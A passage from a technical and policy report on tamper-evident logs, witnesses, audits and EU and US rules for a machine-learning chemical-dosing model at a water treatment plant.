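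The inspector combines H₁₋₄ with H₅₋₆ and checks that the result is R₆. Then the inspector combines H₅₋₆ with H₇₋₈ to get H₅₋₈, combines that with H₁₋₄, and checks that the result is R₈. Since H₁₋₄ and H₅₋₆ fit both roots, the original six entries have not changed. If somebody had altered entry 3 in the meantime, the plant could not find hashes that fit both.

#### Searching without missing anything

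Crosby and Wallach also attach labels to the hashes. Suppose every point in the tree is labelled with the highest dose among the entries below it, and the hash above covers that label. If an investigator asks for all doses over 45 milligrams per litre and the label on H₁₋₄ is 33, the plant can leave out those four entries and the investigator can still be sure that none of them exceeds 45. Similar labels would let the plant delete old camera frames and prove that none of them was marked as important. Both uses require the labels to be correct when the entries are added.

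Certificate Transparency uses the same kind of tree (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). Organisations that issue website certificates submit them to public logs, where website owners can look for wrongly issued certificates. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published a second version of the specification (IETF, 2021).

### Attacks that leave every hash valid

#### Deleting the latest entries

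If someone removes entry 8,413 from the end of the log, the rest of the chain is still correct, so somebody else has to know how long the log should be to notice the deletion. The logger could send a heartbeat, a short signed message with the latest entry number and root, every five minutes even when nothing has happened. If an earlier heartbeat gave 8,413 and the log now ends at 8,412, an entry is missing. A missing heartbeat should raise an alarm, because otherwise an intruder could make the deletion look like a period when the logger was off.

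In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logger also writes a closing entry and then erases its last key. An intruder who cuts the log short cannot forge a closing entry at the earlier position, because the key for that position no longer exists on the machine.

#### Leaving entries out

Hashes cannot reveal an entry that never reached the log. Sequence numbers can reveal a missing entry only if an intruder cannot reassign them. If the logger numbers its own entries, an intruder who has compromised it can omit the record of one dose and give its number to the next.

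The waterworks can compare the log with the controller's records, provided the controller stores the number that arrives with each dose. Even a simple count helps, because if the controller received 1,440 setpoints in a day and the log has 1,437, three entries are missing. Operators' changes follow no schedule, so the controller should number those itself.

#### Adding entries late

An intruder could hold back the afternoon's entries, edit them in the evening and add them with afternoon timestamps. A Merkle root sent to an outside computer at 15:00 would expose this, because it would not cover the late entries.

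The outside computer can also establish the earliest time the logger could have added an entry. At 14:00 it sends the logger a fresh random number, which the logger writes into the hash chain. Nobody could have known the number before then, so the logger must have added all later entries in the chain after 14:00. If entry 8,412 comes after the number and the 15:00 root covers it, the logger added it between 14:00 and 15:00.

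#### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest plant could keep one log for its engineers that records a dose of 48.0 and another for the regulator that records 31.7. Each log would have a valid root and valid proofs, so the engineers and the regulator would discover the difference only by comparing roots.

Independent parties called witnesses make that comparison routine. Each witness stores the last root it accepted, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new root only if the proof holds. Suppose the regulator accepts a root only if two of three named witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

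The witnesses should not share an administrator with the plant. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that logging machines can partly serve as witnesses for one another. Two machines exchange their latest hashes, and each writes the other's hash into its own log. If two neighbouring waterworks did this every hour, an intruder who rewrote one plant's log would also have to rewrite the other's to hide the change.

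### Transparency services for signed statements

An IETF working group called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) has extended the idea behind Certificate Transparency to signed statements about other products, mainly software. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A vendor signs a statement, for instance that model 5 has a particular manifest hash. A transparency service checks the signature and its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log, and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof that a plant can check offline. The published example uses a log of eight entries, so its proof contains three hashes.

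SCITT would help a waterworks supervise its vendors. If the plant server refuses any model without a receipt, someone who has stolen the vendor's signing key cannot give one plant a special version without leaving an entry the vendor can find. The statement can contain just a hash, which keeps the model private. SCITT is less suited to recording every dose, although the plant could register one root a day.

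The architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt format and was published by the IETF on June 30. A format for signing hashes followed on July 13, according to the slides for the group's July meeting (IETF, 2026). Birkholz's draft of the programming interface for submitting statements had been approved but was still waiting for an editor in August.

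At the July meeting, participants reported registering one statement with two independent services and verifying both receipts. A European research project asked to use SCITT for AI bills of materials. The group discussed whether to wind down after its current work or take on a new charter, so it is unclear who would develop the standards further for AI.

### Fitting the design to a plant

Making the log tamper-evident takes little computation. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing, so signing took more than 80% of the time. Those figures are from a 2009 computer running an office-style log, and there appear to be few published measurements on plant controllers. But even a device a thousand times slower would need about 0.6 seconds per entry, and the dosing model produces one entry a minute.

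A small controller could leave the signing to the plant server and do only the steps that use changing keys. These steps take a few hashes per entry and, with SHA-256, 64 bytes of memory for the current key and the latest hash. If a controller cannot do this, a gateway beside it can log the controller's traffic instead.

#### Broken links and backlogs

A remote site that loses its connection for a week builds up 10,080 entries, or about 20 megabytes. When the link returns, the site can send a new root with one short proof that the log still contains everything from before the outage. The proof cannot reveal edits to entries written during the outage, because no root covering them had left the site. Only erasing the keys protects those entries, so a site with an unreliable link needs both methods.

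Schneier and Kelsey treat how often the logger makes contact as an adjustable setting. A plant that expects more frequent break-ins should have the logger send its entries out more often. If a long outage fills the disk, the logger should drop the bulkiest data, such as video, and add an entry listing what it dropped. It should not overwrite the oldest entries, because that would look the same as an attack.

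Staff can pass on a hash by telephone. Schneier and Kelsey suggested shortening the hash to 20 digits when starting a log this way, but acknowledged that this gives no protection against someone who prepares two messages with the same short hash. A modern computer can quickly make the roughly ten billion attempts needed to find such a pair, so staff should read out all 64 characters instead.

#### One-way gateways

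A data diode lets tree roots out of the plant but lets nothing in, so the witness cannot request a proof and the logger cannot confirm which of its messages arrived. The dosing log is small enough for the plant to send every entry through the diode, and the witness can then build the tree itself. If there is a gap in the entry numbers, an engineer can bring the missing entries out on removable media.

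For a larger log, the plant could send each root with consistency proofs from several earlier roots, in case the most recent of those roots did not arrive. The witness cannot send random numbers in through the diode, so it can establish only the latest time at which the logger could have added an entry. SCITT receipts would have to come in with the model updates.

#### Storage that cannot be overwritten

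None of these methods prevents deletion. Schneier and Kelsey write that preventing it requires write-once hardware, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. A year of the dosing log is about one gigabyte and fits on a single DVD. Crosby and Wallach's tree suits write-once storage because the hash of a completed group of entries never changes, so the logger can write everything in a fixed order without rewriting earlier data.

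Some products sold as write-once use ordinary disks and block overwriting in software, which an administrator may be able to bypass. A real write-once disc can still go missing, so the waterworks should keep a copy at another site.

### When a blockchain adds something

Some proposals for industrial logs put the records on a blockchain, which is a hash chain that several computers copy, with a procedure for agreeing on each new block of entries. The waterworks can use a hash chain on its own, so a blockchain is useful only if the waterworks needs that agreement procedure.

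The inference log does not need a blockchain. One server records all the doses, so nobody disputes their order, and witnesses can detect a second version of the log. A blockchain, which gets its participants to agree on the order of entries, is useful when several organisations write to the same record, must act on it at once, and do not trust any one of them to run it. Suppose five utilities draw from one reservoir under a shared daily allowance. If they used a witnessed log, two of them could each take the last of the allowance before a witness noticed that they had received different versions. A blockchain could let them settle whose claim came first before either drew any water.

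The computers need working connections to reach agreement. Common designs need at least 3f + 1 computers to tolerate f dishonest ones (four to tolerate one), and they stop accepting entries if too many computers lose contact. A plant with an unreliable link would have to queue its entries locally and protect the queue with the methods above.

The waterworks can also publish its daily root on a public blockchain, which then serves as an extra witness. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper for the same purpose. A public blockchain is harder for any one organisation to control than a witness such as a regulator or a neighbouring plant, but the waterworks would have to pay a fee and depend on a system it has no contract with.

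### False entries in an intact log

A well-witnessed log proves what the plant recorded and by when, but like a signature on a sensor reading, it does not prove that the record was true. SCITT has the same limit. Birkholz and colleagues note that registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it, and that issuers can register some statements and withhold others.

*Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which John Kelsey similarly warns that cryptographic logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes the entries. After a break-in, an intruder has the current key and can continue the log with plausible doses and valid codes.

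The intruder can also mislead investigators about when the break-in happened. Schneier and Kelsey describe an attacker who leaves the real intrusion out of the log and writes entries about a fake one hours later. If the waterworks believed the fake time, it would trust several hours of entries that the attacker controlled. Investigators should date the break-in from evidence outside the attacker's reach, such as captured network traffic or tank levels that staff recorded by hand, and treat every later entry as suspect.

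## What an audit can establish, and who can demand one

A regulator, an insurer or the owners of the waterworks may want to know whether they can trust the dosing model and its records. The plant's engineers are badly placed to answer, because they would be judging their own work. An audit is an independent judgement of whether a system, or the way people run it, meets a stated criterion.

### How an audit differs from logging, monitoring and investigation

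| Activity | Typical question at the waterworks | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | What dose did the model send at 14:10? | Software |
| Monitoring | Do this week's doses still agree with the jar tests? | Plant staff, with software |
| Incident investigation | Why did the pump deliver 48 milligrams per litre when 31.7 was right? | Plant staff, sometimes with the vendor or the authorities |
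| Audit | Did two named engineers approve every model installed this year, as the plant's rules require? | Someone who neither built nor runs the system |

The value of passing an audit depends on the criterion used. Suppose the plant requires an engineer to review every drift alarm within a day. Staff who get 1,750 false alarms and two real ones in a year could comply by marking every alarm "no action". A better criterion would specify a result that the auditor can test, for example that staff can recalculate any dose from the past year to within 0.01 milligrams per litre.

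An engineer from a neighbouring waterworks could be independent enough to do the audit. An outside firm that the vendor chose and paid would have a reason to be lenient. Independent experts can be hard to find, since few people know both coagulation and machine learning, and some of them sell dosing models. A pair of auditors, one from each field, may be easier to find.

### What an auditor of the dosing model can check

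| Subject | From records | By a test | What neither settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in service | Its manifest has the hash that two engineers approved | The server refuses a copy with one altered file | Whether the model contains a hidden backdoor |
| Logged doses | Replay gives the same doses, and the controller counted as many setpoints | A test dose appears in the log with the right time and version | Whether someone falsified a reading before it reached the server |
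| Dose limits | No logged command lies outside 10 to 60 mg/L | The controller refuses a setpoint of 70 mg/L | Whether every dose inside the limits is safe |
| Fallback controller | The log gives the date and length of each takeover | The fallback takes over when someone unplugs the model server | How it would perform in a storm worse than any so far |
| Turbidimeter | The calibration log has readings from before and after each adjustment | Its reading matches a laboratory sample | How cloudy the river really was last March |
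| Training data | The signed export matches the one in the lineage graph | Repeating the training gives the same weights | Whether the stored readings were true |

Records and tests provide different evidence, even about the same part. If the log contains no command above 60 milligrams per litre, the controller may be rejecting higher commands, or the model may never have sent one. The auditor can find out whether the controller rejects them by sending a setpoint of 70. This should be done on a spare controller or with the pump disconnected, and if a spare is used, the auditor should confirm that it runs the same program as the live one. If a test does involve the live plant, staff should mark the period in the historian so that the false setpoint can be kept out of later training exports.

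Unplugging the model server on a calm day is a reasonable test if an operator stands by. It shows that the fallback starts, but gives little evidence of how well the fallback doses in a storm.

Auditors often examine a random sample. If 1% of log entries are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If an intruder changed a single entry out of the year's 526,000, the same sample has about one chance in 1,750 of including it. The dosing model is small enough for an auditor to replay the whole year, so that check doesn't need sampling. Sampling is still useful when a person has to make the comparison, such as matching calibration sheets to instruments. The auditor should get the log's latest root before choosing the entries, so that nobody can alter the chosen ones unnoticed.

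A finding also applies only to the period and versions that the auditor examined. If the waterworks installs a new model the following week, the old finding still supports the release procedure but does not cover the new weights. At a company that retrains several models a day, as Liveline does, only the procedure is worth auditing.

### A model that the plant cannot inspect

Many plants will buy a model instead of training one. The vendor may treat the weights and training data as trade secrets and run the model in a sealed device or on its own computers. The plant then cannot hash the weights, repeat the training or find out whether any of the data came from a badly calibrated sensor.

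The plant can still observe the model from outside. A gateway that the plant owns can log every input and output. Engineers can also send the model the same 1,000 stored rows of readings each week and compare the doses with the previous week's. If the doses change by more than rounding would explain, and the vendor has not announced a new version, something has changed without the plant's approval. Unchanged doses are weaker evidence that the model is the same, because a new version might differ only in conditions that the 1,000 rows leave out. The test should run on a separate copy of the model so that no test dose reaches the pump, but the plant may have to rely on the vendor's assurance that the copy matches the model in use.

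An independent auditor could go further by examining the training records at the vendor's offices, under a confidentiality agreement, and telling the plant only whether they meet the criterion. The plant would have to rely on the auditor's judgement, so it has good reason to appoint the auditor itself.

The vendor has little reason to allow any of this unless the contract requires it. Helpful terms would:

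- give every change to the weights, scaling constants or code a new version identifier, and let no change take effect without the plant's approval
- give the plant its complete inference log, in a format that other software can read
- let an auditor chosen by the plant inspect the training data, lineage and test results
- oblige the vendor to preserve evidence, and to warn the plant within a fixed time, if it discovers bad data or a stolen key behind the plant's model
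- place the weights, code and training records with a third party, who releases them if the vendor closes or ends support
- state whether the vendor may train other customers' models on the plant's data.

The deposit with a third party matters because plant equipment often outlasts the company that supplied its software. It should include everything listed in the manifest, and the auditor should try installing the model from the deposit.

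These terms go beyond the December 2025 joint guidance, which advises owners to obtain disclosure of the AI in a product and a way to switch it off. A small waterworks may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but several utilities could buy together or all use one standard set of requirements. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes planned NIST guidance that would help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need from an AI system.

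### Duties under the EU AI Act

If the waterworks were in the European Union, some of these records could become compulsory. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists several groups of these systems, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

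The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, who uses it. A waterworks that trains its own model is both. In the text adopted in 2024, the duties closest to this subject are:

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
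| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system as the instructions describe, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, following a written plan |

Later amendments changed several parts of the Act, so an owner should check the current wording of each article.

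*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists three purposes for the logs under Article 12. They should help identify risks and major modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer supervise daily use. The Act also specifies minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and who verified the results, but not for a waterworks. A provider might therefore log only errors and restarts and argue that this is enough, although nobody could reconstruct a dose from those records. Article 12 also does not require the log to be tamper-evident.

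Six months is a short time to keep logs when a problem develops slowly. If the waterworks learned in October that intruders had been in the plant in March, it could already have lawfully deleted the March entries. US federal agencies have a longer baseline, which Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* gives as six months of immediately searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. The dosing log is small, so the waterworks could easily keep it for as long as the model, or anything trained from it, is in use.

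Article 72 gives the provider a reason to collect results from the plants that use its model. At a waterworks, these are jar-test results and the turbidity of treated water, because the model's input readings alone cannot reveal concept drift. The deployer holds these results, so the contract should specify who sends them, how often, and what the provider may do with them.

#### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

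None of the duties in the table applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, also gives the December 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

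The compliance deadline for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes concern about the original deadline to a shortage of standards and technical guidelines.

Under the 2024 text, systems that were on the market before the duties began must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Act does not specify whether routine retraining is a significant design change. A new type of model probably would be, while new weights from newer data are harder to classify.

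#### Who may inspect what

Under the Act, providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance and don't need an independent audit before sale. Authorities can later request the documentation, logs under the provider's control and, in limited circumstances, source code. The Act gives the waterworks no general right to inspect its vendor's training data, so that right has to come from the contract.

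### Is a dosing optimiser a safety component?

The duties apply only if the dosing model is a safety component. The Act as adopted defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The second half of the definition seems to include the model. The controller would accept a dose of 10 milligrams per litre when the right one is 31.7, so the model could let microbes through for hours before anyone noticed.

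An explanatory passage in the Act suggests a narrower reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in data centres. A vendor could argue that a dosing model is ordinary process control, sold to save chemicals, and that a waterworks cannot treat this river without dosing. But the waterworks can dose without the *model*, since it has a fallback controller. That still leaves open whether choosing a dose "directly" protects anyone.

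According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the European Commission's draft guidance says an AI system can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. But the passage concerns regulated products and their safety components. The infrastructure category in Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, so the same reasoning may not apply there.

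A practical test is to assume that the model sends the worst dose the controller allows and ask what else would protect the public. An independent outlet valve would offer only limited protection, because it sometimes fails and closing it for long leaves people without water. By this test, the model as configured is probably a safety component. The case for classifying it as one would be much weaker if the controller kept the model's dose within 2 milligrams per litre of the fallback formula's and the plant had shown that every dose in that range was safe.

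Other models at the plant are easier to classify. A model that forecasts when a pump will need maintenance is probably outside the category if operators have other warnings of a failure. A model that decides when to close the outlet valve is clearly inside it. The Act's explanatory text excludes components used only for cyber security, so a model used only to detect intruders would also be outside the category.

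The vendor usually makes this classification first, and avoids a lot of work if the answer is no. Before buying, the waterworks should ask for the vendor's reasoning in writing, including the assumed dose limits. If operators later widen those limits, the classification may no longer hold.

### Standards for AI logs

Two unfinished standards should make Article 12 more specific: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that covers logging among other subjects. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had reached public enquiry, an earlier stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, intended for use with a risk management system. Final drafts normally go to a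 vote of about two months, so the standard could be published soon after that.

Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, and the European standard refers to it and maps its own clauses to the Act. Because of that mapping, a provider who follows the European standard can be presumed to comply with the Act. A vendor who advertises conformity with ISO/IEC 24970 alone therefore has good evidence of its logging method but would not get the presumption.

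VDE describes both drafts as they stood in December 2025. Under the international draft, a system would keep logs during routine operation, when automated checks find something, and when a person intervenes. The logs would record details of errors and how the system handled them, including retries and switches to a fallback, along with times and the identity of components and users. The draft also covers who may read or delete the logs. The European draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in sensor values or performance, from changes in its users or surroundings, and adds requirements for monitoring after sale.

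The international draft sets no fixed format, though an annex offers a sample data structure, so the waterworks could end up with a log built mainly around errors. Such a log would miss two of the five causes of the overdose discussed earlier, a bad sensor flagged "good" and a wrong minimum that the controller applies correctly, because neither raises an error. The plant would have to specify that routine operation means every dose, with its inputs and the controller's response. VDE also reports that the draft reserves long-term storage for logs that law or regulation requires, which could encourage a vendor to delete other logs that an investigator needs.

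### What the United States has published

An executive order of 29 September 2026 required US federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, explains that for now the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that nobody has to rewrite old contracts or regulations. Calling a dosing model "SI" does not imply that it has superhuman abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". Anyone searching for guidance should try both terms, and a new contract should define whichever one it uses.

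NIST has several relevant projects, none of them finished. The April 2026 note by Sheh and Stanley announces a profile that applies NIST's general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. Its topics include plant monitoring that checks whether conditions have left the range in which engineers verified the model, bills of materials that make recommendations traceable, and fail-safe controllers with predictable behaviour. The profile is also meant to account for old equipment and limited resources. So far there are no procedures or tests that an auditor could use as criteria, and the note gives no date for a draft.

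A second project is the revision of the OT security guide that supplied the basic definitions used here. In a call for comments that closed in February 2026, NIST proposed new or expanded guidance on artificial intelligence and machine learning in OT. The draft came out in September, with comments open until 30 November. The announcement of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) lists fuller treatment of water systems, asset management, network monitoring and zero trust, but does not mention machine learning. The draft may still discuss it, but the announcement gives a plant no reason to expect detailed advice on versioning or auditing models.

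A third, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is more directly about securing AI. The preliminary draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It is meant for organisations of every kind and builds on a framework that NIST describes as voluntary.

The fourth concerns incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces IR 8621, a report on a May meeting attended by more than 400 people. The report lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. NIST has therefore recognised the need for guidance on what evidence to keep after an AI incident but has not yet written it.

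The slides from that meeting, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, still used the older term. They outlined plans for two workstreams, one for cyberattacks on AI and the other for misuse and malfunction. A plant often cannot tell at first which kind of incident it has, as with the falsified reading and the dirty lens, so staff should copy the log and photograph the lens before anyone cleans it.

### Voluntary guidance or legal duties

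The main argument for voluntary guidance is that plants differ. A rule to keep every input would be easy to follow for the dosing model but impractical for one that uses cameras. Detailed rules also become outdated, as the compulsory software baseline for the US grid did. Compulsory rules might also make a small utility's only engineer spend time on forms instead of on the sensors.

Supporters of legal duties argue that the incentives to keep logs are weak. A log costs money every day but may be useful only once in ten years, and much of the benefit then goes to others, including customers and other plants that could avoid the same failure. A vendor may even prefer to have no record showing that its model was at fault.

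The evidence that a duty to keep records would improve them is suggestive. The teams that Leest and colleagues studied rarely linked model versions to their monitoring data, but most of those teams worked outside industry. No study appears to compare similar plants with and without such a duty, so nobody can yet say how much it would improve their records.

There seems to be no reliable count of plants with machine learning in the control loop. Nozomi Networks' *State of AI in OT Cybersecurity 2026* presents a survey by the trade publication Industrial Cyber, but its aim was to measure the adoption of AI in OT security, not the use of models that run a process. Nozomi also sells OT security products. Without a reliable count, a government cannot estimate how many plants a new duty would cover or what it would cost them.

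In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The figure is the respondents' own estimate and did not concern AI, but it suggests that an auditor should ask how long a plant can run without its model, as well as whether the fallback starts.

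The survey result comes from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, with 18 recommendations for Congress and the administration. According to The IT Nerd, these include stronger requirements for secure product design and more funding for operators with few resources. Both would matter for keeping and auditing records, since a waterworks cannot log data its equipment does not report and may be unable to pay for an auditor.

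The two positions are partly compatible, because a law can require a result and let the plant choose the method. For closed-loop models whose failure could hurt people, the law could require plants to be able to reconstruct any output from the past few years and to give the authorities and an independent auditor access to the evidence. A waterworks could comply by keeping a complete log, and a plant with cameras could agree on a sampling plan with its regulator. Advisory models could stay under voluntary guidance, unless operators routinely approve whatever the model recommends.

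Such a duty would also need inspectors, because a plant could neglect or falsify a compulsory record that no authority ever asks to see.
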